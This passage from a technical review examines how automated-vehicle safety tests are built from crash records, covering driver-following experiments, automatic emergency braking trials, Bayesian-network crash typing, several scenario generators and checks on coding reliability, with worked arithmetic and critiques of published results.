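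The same driver's delay can also vary with the situation. *A Simulation-Based Study of the Effect of Brake Light Flashing Frequency on Driver Brake Behavior* cites earlier findings that the speed and deceleration of the vehicle in front, and the distance to it, affect how quickly people brake.

Realistic values are hard to obtain. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to fit such models to people in driving simulators. In one study, four models fitted to each driver's ordinary following all underestimated how hard the same drivers braked in an emergency. In another, people in a simulator braked less and responded more slowly than people on real roads. Either error would make a test produce too many crashes, whereas a simulated follower that never looks away would produce too few.

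### Experiments on following drivers

People might also drive differently behind an automated vehicle because it moves differently or because they know it is automated. Several experiments have tested for this, though few involve a stop.

In the closest study, Sharma and colleagues put 48 people aged 18 to 30 in a simple simulator with a curved monitor, pedals and a steering wheel. The participants followed another car through eight junctions with stop signs at up to 30 mph. For half the participants, the car in front followed a speed profile the researchers had designed to represent an automated vehicle. It braked at a constant 1, 2.25, 2.75 or 3.25 m/s², waited three seconds, and pulled away at 0.5 m/s². For the other half, it copied the recorded driving of four experienced drivers.

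People braked gradually behind the "automated" car when it slowed at 1 m/s², and late when it braked at any of the three higher rates. Across all the stops, their deceleration differed significantly from that of the car in front (p = 0.04), while the deceleration of people behind the human-based profiles did not (p = 0.85). But the researchers found no significant difference when they tested each of the four braking rates separately. The tests compared each follower with the car in front, so they don't show whether the two groups of followers differed from each other.

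The average gap was 25 metres behind the "automated" car and 46 metres behind the human-based one. This difference may have arisen because the human-based car sometimes accelerated at 2 to 3 m/s² and left people further behind. The smallest gap in both groups was negative, which suggests that at least one person in each ran into the car in front. The report doesn't give the number who did.

A result about how drivers pull away may be more useful for designing tests. After a stop, people behind the "automated" car accelerated at 1.25 m/s² on average, more than twice that car's rate of 0.5 m/s². A driver who expects the car in front to pull away promptly, when it doesn't, is in much the same position as the drivers who roll into a stationary automated vehicle from behind. However, the researchers chose the 0.5 m/s² rate themselves rather than measuring it on a real automated vehicle.

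The participants probably didn't know that the car in front was supposed to be automated, since the researchers had not told them the purpose of the experiment. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested how knowing this affects drivers. On a quiet, straight road in the Netherlands, 18 men drove their own cars behind a Toyota Prius for about a kilometre at up to 60 km/h. One professional driver drove the Prius the same way on every run. On some runs it carried a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel.

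The disguise made no significant difference to how closely people followed (p = 0.72). Half left more room behind the "self-driving" car and half left less. They did cut in closer after overtaking it, and they said they would pull out in front of it with a smaller gap. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) incorrectly cites this experiment as evidence of shorter following distances.

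The smaller gaps can also lead to rear-end crashes. A driver who pulls out close in front of an automated vehicle makes it brake, and the car behind may then hit it, as in the cut-in crashes that Andriola and colleagues grouped together. Testing this requires a car in front as well as one behind.

Other field experiments have been even smaller. Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior following an autonomous vehicle*, compared how people followed automated and human-driven vehicles at speeds of up to 60 km/h. The experiment had ten drivers, according to Soni and colleagues' summary. Those who trusted automated vehicles followed them more closely, those who distrusted them kept further back, and the rest followed both kinds of vehicle in the same way. Two American experiments with nine drivers each found somewhat shorter gaps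 behind automated vehicles. In samples this small, two or three unusual drivers could change the average.

Chen and colleagues studied 63 drivers on a simulated motorway with automated trucks. As the share of trucks rose from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because they were more often behind a truck, and people leave more room behind trucks. They followed each type of vehicle as closely as before. Differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 77% of the variation in the main results, which is a good reason to test with many simulated followers instead of one average driver.

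Those drivers also spent 8% to 14% of their following time less than a second behind the vehicle in front. If people follow as closely on city streets as they do on motorways, the follower in the worked example, exactly one second behind, is close but not unusually so.

In *Promoting trust in HAVs of following manual drivers* (HAVs are highly automated vehicles), researchers at the German Aerospace Center and Chemnitz University of Technology studied unplanned stops, such as those a vehicle might make after a sensor failure. They showed 102 people videos filmed as if from a car two seconds behind an automated shuttle, which pulled over from 30 km/h, braking at 1, 2 or 2.5 m/s². Viewers rated how critical the stop seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, and the ratings were 2.1, 3.2 and 3.5 respectively. Viewers found the shuttle's behaviour easier to understand when it used its turn signal than when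 it used its hazard lights or no signal.

The study nevertheless recommends 2 m/s² for such stops, because people mistook the gentlest braking for a scheduled stop and would not realize that something was wrong. This is a reasonable point about communication, but the recommendation conflicts with the arithmetic above, in which gentler braking always gives the driver behind more room. The videos can't resolve this conflict because viewers couldn't brake. Their "car" copied the shuttle's braking after one second, regardless of how they would have reacted.

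None of these studies measured what people do when a real automated vehicle stops in city traffic for no visible reason. In Sharma and colleagues' simulator, every stop was at a stop sign that the follower could also see. A tester who wants to know how drivers respond when a vehicle hesitates halfway through a right turn would have to run an experiment first or assume the answer.

### Followers that brake automatically

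Many newer cars brake by themselves when the driver doesn't, so in a realistic test the car behind might have automatic emergency braking or adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. For *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) tested both systems on two production cars at a Dutch proving ground in March 2026. They drove the cars at a stationary dummy vehicle and counted a run as successful if the car stopped before hitting the dummy and the safety driver didn't intervene.

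In the standard runs, emergency braking always worked below 40 km/h and became less reliable at higher speeds. The researchers analyzed the effect of speed in 20 runs at up to 70 km/h, of which 16 succeeded. With so few failures, they could not show that speed was the cause (p = 0.45). Cruise control stopped the car almost every time, with some failures at 80 km/h and above. It often started braking gently well before the target, whereas emergency braking started late and reached full force almost immediately.

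In a comparison of 12 runs, the car's speed during the approach also varied about six times as much in the five runs where emergency braking failed as in the seven where it succeeded. The sample is very small, and the researchers describe this as an association, not a cause. If the association holds in larger samples, it would matter a good deal for these tests, because drivers in city queues rarely approach at a steady speed.

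The dummy was stationary throughout, so these runs resemble a car arriving at the back of a queue. They don't show how the systems respond to a vehicle that brakes suddenly just ahead. A tester could still use the results to model automatic brakes in some of the simulated followers, matching the share of cars on the road that have them. It would be sensible to report the results for followers without automatic brakes separately, because good brakes on the car behind can hide a bad stop by the car in front.

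### Whether to leave these crashes out

Some test builders avoid the problem by excluding crashes in which another vehicle rear-ends the tested one. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) consider these crashes irrelevant to testing a driving system because the other driver was negligent. They use a language model to replace them with plausible alternatives.

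There is a good case for leaving these crashes out of the tests. Testers can run only a limited number of scenarios, and one in which the tested vehicle has nothing to do takes the place of one with a pedestrian or a crossing car. In most of these crashes there probably was nothing for the struck vehicle to do, since the driverless vehicles hit from behind were mostly waiting in ordinary traffic.

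But the rule sorts crashes by which bumper was hit, regardless of why the vehicle stopped. Cruise and Zoox both recalled vehicles over unexpected braking after investigations prompted by other road users hitting them from behind. A test set without such crashes would not have revealed either fault. It would also miss badly timed or placed stops, which Goodall considers a more likely cause of these crashes than hard braking.

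Testers could instead sort these crashes by the reason for the stop, which would keep most of the benefit of exclusion without this drawback. They could drop the ordinary queue crashes, or keep one or two as a check, and retain those in which the vehicle was yielding, hesitating, or braking for no clear reason. They would also need to check whether the vehicle or the safety driver was braking. In 18 of the 122 struck-from-behind crashes that Goodall counted, the vehicle had switched to manual control immediately before the impact, so the safety driver may have stopped it.

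Some stops would remain hard to classify. Goodall cites press reports that automated vehicles come to a complete stop at every stop sign and before every right turn on red, as the law requires. Many human drivers only slow down, and the driver behind may expect the vehicle ahead to do the same. A test can hardly penalize a vehicle for obeying the law, but it can check whether the vehicle slows early and evenly enough for the driver behind to see that it will stop.

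## From crash records to scenarios a simulator can run

The speeds, gaps and reaction times in the worked example of the two braking cars are invented. A tester who starts from crash records needs realistic values, and a road, junction type and form of traffic control that suit the crash sequence. *Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2022) describes a procedure for choosing the road and its surroundings. It defines a crash scenario as a crash sequence plus a description of the operational design domain. The procedure uses crashes between human drivers, which are numerous enough to show which sequences happen on which roads.

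### Fifty-five types of intersection crash

The crashes come from the 2016 to 2018 files of the Crash Report Sampling System, the federal sample that Andriola and colleagues also used. Song and colleagues kept intersection crashes between two ordinary passenger vehicles in traffic, and left out those involving alcohol, work zones, buses or emergency vehicles. The remaining 39,850 records represent nearly six million crashes.

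Each sequence contains the three pre-crash fields for each vehicle, followed by the collision and any later events. More than 92% of the sequences have seven events, because most crashes consisted of one collision with nothing recorded afterwards.

The order of these events is partly artificial. The federal fields don't show which driver acted first, so each sequence starts with the vehicle that has the first collision event in the record. As a result, crashes in which a car turns left across the path of an oncoming car fall into two main types. In j2 (9.2% of crashes), the turning car runs into the oncoming one, and in j3 (7.8%), the oncoming car runs into the turning one. Both begin the same way, and a half-second difference could determine which one happens, so a tester could cover both with one scenario run at two timings.

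As in the 2021 study, the authors grouped the sequences by edit distance, but separately within each of ten standard configurations, such as rear-end and head-on. This keeps rare crashes from being absorbed into large clusters. For example, two configurations, one with only eight crashes and the other with nine, each have their own type. The grouping produced 55 types, including 12 for rear-end crashes and 14 for two cars crossing on straight paths.

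In the most common crash type, d12 (17.1%), a car going straight runs into a stopped one. Together with seven similar types, crashes into a stopped vehicle make up about 30% of crashes between human drivers at intersections.

The number of types depends partly on how police fill in their forms. Types d9, d11 and d12 all describe a car going straight into a stopped one. They differ only in whether the record shows that a driver made no attempt to avoid the crash or leaves this unknown, so a simulator could not run them as three different tests.

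### Linking the sequence to the road

To connect the types with roads, lighting and injuries, Song and colleagues built a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from A to B means that the table for B has separate probabilities for each value of A. If arrows run from crash type to traffic control and from crash type to injury, for example, the probability of any combination of the three is

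P(type, control, injury) = P(type) × P(control | type) × P(injury | type)

The network can therefore estimate the frequency of combinations that are too rare to estimate by counting crashes. The 55 crash types, six injury categories and 17 pairings of traffic controls make 5,610 combinations, and adding weather and speed limits would leave most combinations with no crashes, even in a sample of this size. To use the network in this small example, the tester has to assume that once the crash type is known, knowing the traffic control doesn't help predict injury.

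An algorithm set most of the arrows by trying changes to the network one at a time and looking for the best fit, with a penalty for each extra probability that had to be estimated. The researchers then removed the arrow from lighting to weather for simplicity. Crash type ended up in the centre, with its strongest direct links to the manner of collision, traffic control, injury severity, speeding and careless driving.

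According to the paper, the arrow from crash type to traffic control means that knowing the type of crash helps you guess the traffic control. It doesn't mean that the crash caused the traffic control, which was there first. The paper also reports that the links became very weak when the arrows pointed from the road and driver variables to crash type. Crash type has 55 values, so it needs an enormous table when many arrows point to it, and the penalty for size probably outweighed the better fit. The weak links therefore don't show that roads have little effect on crashes.

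### A left turn, worked through

The paper's example for the network is type k3, which makes up 3.9% of the crashes. Vehicle 1 turns left onto a road, and Vehicle 2, going straight along that road, hits it. In the most common version, Vehicle 1 is crossing Vehicle 2's lane to head in the opposite direction.

To answer a query, the software draws simulated crashes from the network, keeps those that meet the condition, and counts them. The counts were averaged over 1,000 runs. The published figures imply about 22,000 draws per run, of which about 857 were k3 crashes.

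| Junction and traffic control in k3 crashes | Average count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four-way, sign for the turning car only | 217 | 25% |
| Three-way, sign for the turning car only | 185 | 22% |
| Four-way, signals for both | 128 | 15% |
| Three-way, no control | 46 | 5% |
| Four-way, no control | 41 | 5% |
| All others | 240 | 28% |

A second query shows that 82% of k3 crashes happened by day and that in 95% neither driver was speeding. The tester now has a fuller abstract scenario: in daylight, at a four-way intersection, a car leaves a side road with a sign and turns left in front of a car on the main road.

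The paper also reports that speeding played a part in 2% of k3 crashes both by day and by night. The match probably results from the network's structure. If the algorithm linked speeding to time of day only through crash type, the two shares will always be equal within a type. Finding out whether speeding matters more at night would require going back to the crash records.

Queries can also start from the outcome. The most frequent types among fatal crashes are j2, j3, k3 and three of the straight crossing types, but not d12, the most common type overall. One of those crossing types, l7, accounts for only 0.2% of all crashes, but in its typical sequence the struck car leaves the road and hits a fixed object. A sequence that stopped at the first collision would not have distinguished these crashes from milder ones.

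### Two results that can't be right

In type i1, a car drifts to its left and sideswipes a stopped vehicle facing the other way. This type makes up 0.2% of the crashes, and the whole configuration it belongs to contains only 117 of the 39,850 records. Yet when Song and colleagues query the network for crashes at signal-controlled intersections, i1 comes first, with an average count of 2,176 at four-way intersections and 263 at three-way ones. That is about a quarter of the total and nearly twice the count for d12. They list i1 among the most frequent types at signals and don't comment on the discrepancy.

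These counts are averages of simulated draws, so they can exceed the number of real crashes. But a type with a share of 0.2% should appear about 55 times in 22,000 draws across all intersections, and this one appears more than 2,400 times at signals alone. The other type in the same configuration, i2, is also far too frequent. Without these two, the ranking looks sensible, with d12 first, followed by the two left-turn types, j2 and j3. The excess counts most likely come from an error in how the network or the query handled this configuration. If a tester sampled scenarios from the published counts, a quarter of the tests at signals would be of a very rare crash.

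The same query has a less visible problem, which is that it can place crashes on roads where they could hardly happen. At a three-way junction, one road ends, so two cars going straight can hardly cross paths. Yet the network produces about 124 straight crossing crashes at three-way junctions with signals, compared with 1,013 at four-way ones. The three-way count is 12% of the four-way count, the same ratio as for left turns across an oncoming car's path, which are possible at both kinds of junction. For rear-end crashes, the ratio is 19%. The network seems to link the junction's shape to the general manner of collision and not to the specific crash type.

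Neither problem makes the method useless, but testers should compare a query's output with the original records before building anything from it.

### What the scenario still lacks

Even a correct query lacks the actual speeds, distances and reaction times that determine whether the k3 scenario ends in a crash. The network includes speed limits but none of these values.

Suppose the turning car starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s², and has to travel 16 metres to clear the other car's lane. This takes four seconds. The other car is 60 metres away when the turn begins.

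| Other car's speed | Driver's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 m/s (47 km/h) | None | Arrives after 4.6 seconds; no contact |
| 17 m/s (61 km/h) | Brakes at 6 m/s² after 1.5 seconds | Stops 10 metres short |
| 17 m/s (61 km/h) | Brakes at 6 m/s² after 2.5 seconds | Hits the turning car at 32 km/h |

All three rows fit the abstract scenario, but only the last is a k3 crash. The tester needs recorded or reconstructed movement data to choose such values.

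An event data recorder can supply a car's speed and braking before an impact. When a human driver hits a stopped automated vehicle from behind, the recorder in the human driver's car is especially useful because it can show when the driver braked, if at all.

Until recently, the US standard for these recorders required five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second, which increases the total from about 10 readings to about 200. The longer period matters because a vehicle that stops, sets off and stops again before a crash can easily take more than five seconds to do so. Reaction times also require frequent readings. A car moving at 17 m/s travels 1.7 metres between readings under the new standard, down from 8.5 metres.

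Carmakers originally had to comply by September 2027. NHTSA proposed a delay after petitions from an industry association, an engineering committee and Stellantis's American subsidiary. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, made the delay final, with a four-year phase-in from 1 September 2028. The requirement covers 25% of applicable vehicles in the first year, then 50%, 75%, and all of them from September 2031, according to *USA - Event Data Recorders*, a summary by the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. Most crashes will therefore involve cars with the shorter recordings for many years. A recorder also doesn't measure the distance to the other vehicle, so an investigator has to work out that distance from the scene or from a second recorder.

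Researchers collect **naturalistic driving data** by recording ordinary traffic from instrumented cars or from above. The data show how fast people approach a junction, how much room they leave and how quickly they brake, and usually include every vehicle in view. But they contain very few crashes. The nuScenes collection, which many simulation researchers use, has 1,000 city scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours in total. Values from such data are realistic for normal driving, but someone about to crash may drive quite differently.

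**In-depth reconstruction.** Specialists can use the crash record and the vehicles' final positions to reconstruct their speeds and paths before impact. *Determination of functional scenarios*, a study on Waymo's research pages, uses two-vehicle intersection crashes from 2017 to 2020 in the federal Crash Investigation Sampling System. It groups them by training a decision tree to distinguish real crashes from randomly generated ones. The branches where real crashes concentrate become scenarios. Because each branch is a list of conditions, an engineer can see why a crash belongs to a scenario. The researchers pruned some of the longer branches by hand.

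Video from a fixed or dashboard camera can show both vehicles and the order of events. To estimate a car's speed, an analyst counts the frames it takes to pass between two points a known distance apart. If the points are 6 metres apart and the car takes 10 frames at 25 frames per second, it covers 6 metres in 0.4 seconds, or 15 m/s. Miscounting by one frame would change the result to 13.6 or 16.7 m/s. Using a longer distance reduces this error, but the result is an average speed that doesn't show any braking along the way.

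### A search through rear-end crashes

Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, derives concrete scenarios from crash records. The records cover 143 crashes between two passenger cars in China from 2017 to 2023, all with video. Zhou reconstructed the cars' movements with the program PC-Crash and chose the most common type, the rear-end crash, for the tests.

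Zhou then built one logical scenario, set on a clear day on a dry, straight, six-lane road with no signals and nothing blocking the view. The stated rule was to use the most common value of each feature, but four-lane roads were more common than six-lane ones (47% and 34%). A combination of common features can also be rare. If these features were independent, only about five of the 143 crashes would have had all of them.

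The scenario has four parameters:

| Parameter | Range | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car, which is behind | 9 to 16.5 m/s | 0.5 |
| Speed of the car in front | 5.5 to 15.5 m/s | 0.5 |
| Distance between them | 13.5 to 32.5 m | 1 |
| Average deceleration of the car in front | 0.05 to 1.85 m/s² | 0.2 |

This gives 60,480 concrete scenarios. Zhou removed values beyond the upper and lower quartiles as outliers. Taken literally, this discards the most extreme half of the values for each parameter, an odd choice when looking for dangerous cases. The average braking of the car in front never exceeds 1.85 m/s², slightly less than the 2 m/s² that Sharma and colleagues cite as comfortable, although random variation can briefly make the car brake harder.

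The driving system under test was Baidu's Apollo 7.0. Running every scenario would take a long time, so Zhou's algorithm searches for the dangerous ones. It changes one of the four values, moves to a nearby combination that it hasn't yet tried, and runs the test. It measures danger by the lowest time to collision during the run, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the new scenario is more dangerous than the last, the search continues from there. If it is less dangerous by an amount Δ, the search still continues from there with probability

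P = e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. These occasional backward steps help the algorithm move away from one group of crashes and find others.

In 11,000 tests, 23% of the scenarios the algorithm chose ended in a crash, compared with 4.4% of randomly chosen ones. Zhou reports that the algorithm found 97% of the crash scenarios, but that total includes only those found by at least one of the four methods compared. The random tests provide an independent estimate of the total. If 4.4% of all 60,480 scenarios in the grid end in a crash, there are about 2,640 crash scenarios, and the algorithm found about 2,530 of them, or 96%, which supports Zhou's claim for this grid.

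The published coverage figures also imply that the other three methods ran about 15,000 tests each, not the stated 11,000. If so, the new algorithm did better with fewer tests.

The scenarios are less convincing as a record of how crashes begin. The ranges come from reconstructed crashes, but the combinations of values are new, and in every run a car approaches a slower one. Apollo also takes over with its speed and distance already set, so the test doesn't measure whether a system would have slowed down earlier. In the most extreme combination, Apollo starts 13.5 metres behind a car and is closing at 11 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 1.2 seconds.

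### Learning the moment of impact

*Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the tester choose the type of collision in advance. The crashes are synthetic, despite the title. For the motorway scenarios, the researchers combined car positions from different moments in drone recordings of German motorways, so that two cars that never collided overlap. For the intersections, they ran a traffic simulation until road users collided. For both settings, they collected 7,000 collisions of each of three types (front impact, left sideswipe and right sideswipe).

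Seven numbers describe each collision, covering the vehicles' relative position, heading and speed at that moment. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses these into five numbers and can approximately rebuild the original seven from them. A simple clustering method sorted the compressed data into groups that matched the three types with 99% purity, compared with 58% for the original numbers.

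To generate a crash, the system starts with a model that predicts how ordinary traffic will move. When another vehicle comes close enough to be a risk, the system adjusts the model in up to 30 small steps so that the predicted movement ends near the chosen type of impact. The small steps are meant to keep the movement plausible.

Compared with a simpler method, this raised the share of motorway runs that ended in the chosen crash type from 1.2% to 14.7% for left sideswipes and from 0.7% to 11.0% for right sideswipes. For front impacts, the share fell from 1.6% to 0.6%. At intersections, the share rose for all three types, but only 3.5% to 5.9% of runs ended in the chosen type, while 11% to 19% ended in a collision of any type.

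Lu and colleagues describe their results as faithful to real risky behaviour, but their measurements show only that the final positions resemble those in their own synthetic collisions. The events before impact come from a model of normal driving that the system has adjusted to produce a crash, and the method does not require a driver to notice the danger or brake. Lu and colleagues plan to add real crash data and longer interactions.

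### Rewriting crash reports with a language model

Parashar and Fan use federal reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, so their scenarios should be the closest to the crashes in earlier sections. They began with 2,295 records and removed those with redacted narratives, leaving 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements.

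That filter probably removed more crashes in which the automated vehicle was stopped than the instruction to avoid rear-end collisions did, because "stopped" is not one of the three permitted movements. In 104 of the remaining records, both vehicles were going straight at an intersection.

The researchers sorted the 235 crashes into 20 clusters and generated one scenario for each. GPT-5.2 wrote a new crash description based on the examples, converted it into simulator settings, and then adjusted the speeds and positions to bring the vehicles closer together. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the road type, the vehicles' movements and the presence or absence of a work zone all matched the cluster.

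The language model largely makes up the course of events. Its instructions list the other vehicle's options in the simulator: follow a path normally, brake suddenly, or accelerate and then brake. The new descriptions often use these options. For one cluster, the original narratives contained no useful information about the crash, but the model wrote that a car ran a red light, accelerated and then braked abruptly in the middle of the intersection.

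The adjustment step reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the 16 scenarios that needed it, but only five of the 20 scenarios ended with a gap under 2 metres, the collision threshold in the instructions. Four of those five were the scenarios with traffic cones, which were already under the threshold before any adjustment. Parashar and Fan found that the tested software often ran into cones. This finding could be useful, but the software was only the Intelligent Driver Model, the simple car-following formula from the previous section, and not a commercial driving system.

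### Copying the response before impact

In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) present CrashSim, the generator most focused on the seconds before a crash. They divide a crash into four stages: a driver forms an intention, becomes aware of a risk, makes an emergency response, and collides. They argue that earlier generators often skip the emergency response and produce drivers who accelerate into the tested car.

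CrashSim draws on reconstructed crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded people driving their own cars. It adds a crash to an ordinary nuScenes scene in four steps:

1. A vision-language model (GPT-4o) looks at a map of the scene and picks a vehicle that could plausibly come into conflict with the tested car, and a manoeuvre for it.
2. The system searches its library for a real crash or near-crash with a similar manoeuvre and similar motion over the previous two seconds.
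3. It copies the next six seconds of that vehicle's movement, as changes in distance and direction every half second, and applies them from the chosen vehicle's position in the new scene.
4. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic trajectories step by step, generates the traffic. It steers the chosen vehicle towards the copied movement and the timing of its stages.

Emergency response took up 32% of the process in the real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's scenarios, and 12% when the researchers switched off the retrieval of real crashes. Over six seconds, these shares would be about 1.9, 1.3 and 0.7 seconds. Retrieval closes half of the gap between the simulated and real crashes, but the simulated drivers still respond for less time than real ones.

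The stages describe the vehicle's movement well enough for a simulator, but despite their names, they don't measure what the driver noticed. "Risk awareness" begins when the time to collision, the closing speed or the distance crosses a threshold, so a driver looking at a phone would count as aware. "Emergency response" requires braking, so a driver who only swerved would not count as responding.

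The mix of crash types is also close to the national statistics. About 9% of the scenarios would have to change category to match them exactly, compared with 28% without the vision-language model. The match is close partly because the researchers include the real frequencies in the model's instructions.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five driving programs on it. The programs' normalized scores differed by at most 0.08 on ordinary nuScenes scenes and by up to 0.58 on the new set. One program trained to imitate human drivers tended to brake late or not at all when the car in front slowed down. Another, based on rules, avoided collisions by making abrupt, unstable manoeuvres.

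While CrashSim generates a scenario, the tested car follows its recorded path from nuScenes. The researchers then keep the scenario fixed and let the driving program control the car. If the program slows down earlier than the recorded driver did, the other vehicle may make its emergency response at the wrong moment, as with the replayed follower in the previous section. The researchers list more reactive traffic as a goal for future work.

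### Before the collision, or only the collision?

| Generator | Source of the crashes | Events before the collision | Tested vehicle's usual part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | 143 reconstructed crashes | One pattern, with realistic ranges in new combinations | Approaches a slower car from behind |
| Lu and colleagues | Synthetic collisions | Ordinary driving, adjusted to end in a chosen impact | Hits a vehicle in front or collides side to side |
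| Parashar and Fan | 235 reports of automated-vehicle crashes | A new story from a language model | Any, except rear-end and head-on crashes |
| Peng and colleagues | Reconstructed crashes and near-crashes | Recorded motion of one vehicle, including its braking | Mostly hits with its front |

Only CrashSim copies the course of a real event, and only for one vehicle over six seconds. Six seconds is long enough to include a late braking response but may be too short for a vehicle that stops, sets off and stops again. None of the four starts from an ordered chain of events such as S1-A1-S1-X21.

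They also concentrate on crashes in which the tested vehicle runs into something or collides from the side, so they offer little for the most common crash of automated vehicles. The older procedure is more flexible because Song and colleagues numbered the vehicles consistently so that a tester could run each scenario twice, with the automated vehicle in either position. In d12, it would first approach a stopped car and then be the stopped car. For the second run, a method like CrashSim's could supply a following driver who brakes as late as a real one did, provided that the simulated driver also reacts to the automated vehicle.

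## Checking that the scenario types are reliable and complete

Researchers have to group crashes into types before they can fill in speeds and distances. If a second reader would have coded the reports differently, or if the same groups would not appear in a new sample, a tester could spend a lot of simulator time on a crash type that exists only because of the coding. Even if the types are real, they may leave out some of the most important crashes.

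### Would two readers extract the same sequence?

To find out, two people can code the same reports separately and compare their answers. The plain percentage of matching answers is misleading, because two coders will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

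Suppose two coders each decide that the automated vehicle stopped in 42% of crashes, as in the 2021 study. They would agree on 51% of crashes by chance (0.42² + 0.58²), so if they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.79. Suppose instead that each uses the label "yields" for 9% of crashes, also the 2021 figure. Chance agreement is then 84%, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.39. When one coder used that label, the other would have used it less than half the time.

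Agreement on whole sequences is harder still. If two coders agree on each event 90% of the time, and agreement on one event is independent of agreement on the others, they will produce the same three-event sequence for only 73% of crashes. Reporting the edit distance between their two versions of each crash would be fairer, because it accounts for partial matches. The researchers could then cluster each coder's sequences separately and see whether the same groups appear.

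None of this was possible in the 2021 study because it had only one coder, but Song and colleagues did review the phrases a second time before assigning labels.

Andriola and colleagues started from the same labels and don't report comparing coders either. They seem to have used some labels differently. None of the 168 sequences from 2021 contains both "stops" and "yields", but the most common sequences in three of the 13 later clusters contain both, one after the other. Perhaps the later reports were more detailed, or the coding habits changed.

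The 2021 clusters depend heavily on that choice of label. If the coder had written "stops" wherever the published list has "yields", 11 of the 15 crashes in the Yield cluster would have had the same sequence as a crash in the Stop cluster. The Stop cluster would have grown from 34% of the sample to about 40%, and the Yield cluster would probably have disappeared.

### Do the groups survive other methods?

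Song tested the effect of such choices in the dissertation. *Impact of Event Encoding and Dissimilarity Measures on Traffic Crash Characterization* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2023) is a shorter version of that work. The data were the 2,676 single-vehicle interstate crashes mentioned earlier, all involving human drivers.

The federal records for these crashes use 123 types of event. Song merged similar types into a list of 59 and then a list of 30. For example, the full list has 30 kinds of fixed object that a vehicle can hit. The second list sorts them into three classes by how likely they are to cause injury, and the third puts them all in one class. Merging the types reduced the number of distinct sequences from 1,535 to 1,105 and then to 550.

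Song combined each list with five ways of measuring distance, sorted the crashes into 15 clusters each time, and compared the clusters with the 15 crash types in the federal database. The score, called the adjusted Rand index, is Cohen's kappa applied to pairs of crashes. It is based on how often the two classifications agree about whether a pair belongs in the same group, across roughly 3.6 million pairs. Again, 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

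| Distance measure | 123 event types | 59 event types | 30 event types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain edit distance | 0.313 | 0.355 | 0.265 |
| Substitution cheaper if one event often follows the other | 0.313 | 0.316 | 0.248 |
| Substitution cheaper if both events tend to lead to the same next event | 0.193 | 0.171 | 0.184 |
| As in the second row, with insertion costs that depend on neighbouring events | 0.319 | 0.359 | 0.249 |
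| As in the third row, with insertion costs that depend on neighbouring events | 0.218 | 0.223 | 0.194 |

The scores range from 0.17 to 0.36, so the results depend on the method. They hardly support the 2023 paper's conclusion that measures that take account of context tend to do well. Both measures based on a shared next event use context, and they did worst. The top-scoring measure beat plain edit distance by only 0.004, and it had an advantage because the researchers tried 41 settings for it and kept the one that agreed best with the federal types. They then used the same test to compare it with the other measures.

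Song and colleagues treat a score of about 0.28 or more as satisfactory because Wu and colleagues accepted a kappa of 0.28 in 2016. The two figures are comparable only if Wu and colleagues also calculated kappa on pairs. A high score isn't obviously the goal, because there would be no reason to extract sequences if the clusters matched the federal types perfectly.

Comparing the clusterings with each other would test stability more directly. Neither version gives a score for that, but the descriptions of the clusters help. The five largest clusters were much the same with 123 and 59 event types. They included vehicles going straight that ran off the road to the left, and others that ran off to the right. With 30 types, left and right were no longer separate events, and the largest cluster was a vague group in which something happened to a vehicle going straight. Song recommends the two more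 detailed lists of event types for building test scenarios and the shortest for estimating crash frequencies.

Song also read through the clusters made with the full list to check whether the crashes in each belonged together. By Song's count, 56 of the 2,676 crashes (2%) were in the wrong cluster. But the standard was lenient, because for 13 of the 15 clusters, a crash counted as correct if the vehicle had left the road on either side. In one cluster, the representative crash is a speeding car that leaves a curve to the left. A third of the cluster's 236 crashes began with the car leaving to the right, and none of those counted as errors. A scenario built from the representative crash would have the wrong direction for that third.

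Nobody has published the same tests for automated vehicles. The interstate sequences had 5.6 events on average, about twice as many as the California automated-vehicle sequences. Changing one label in a two-event sequence changes half of it, so the automated-vehicle clusters are probably more sensitive to label changes.

Comparing the 2021 and 2026 clusters gives a rough idea of how reliable the scenario types are. Both sets include a cluster for vehicles struck after stopping. Hesitation had its own cluster in 2021, but "stop, start, stop" is not the most common sequence in any of the 13 later clusters. Disengagement was central to two of the seven earlier clusters but appears in the most common sequence of only one later cluster. However, the sample, the labels and the number of clusters all changed between the studies, so we can't tell which change caused these differences.

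### Resampling

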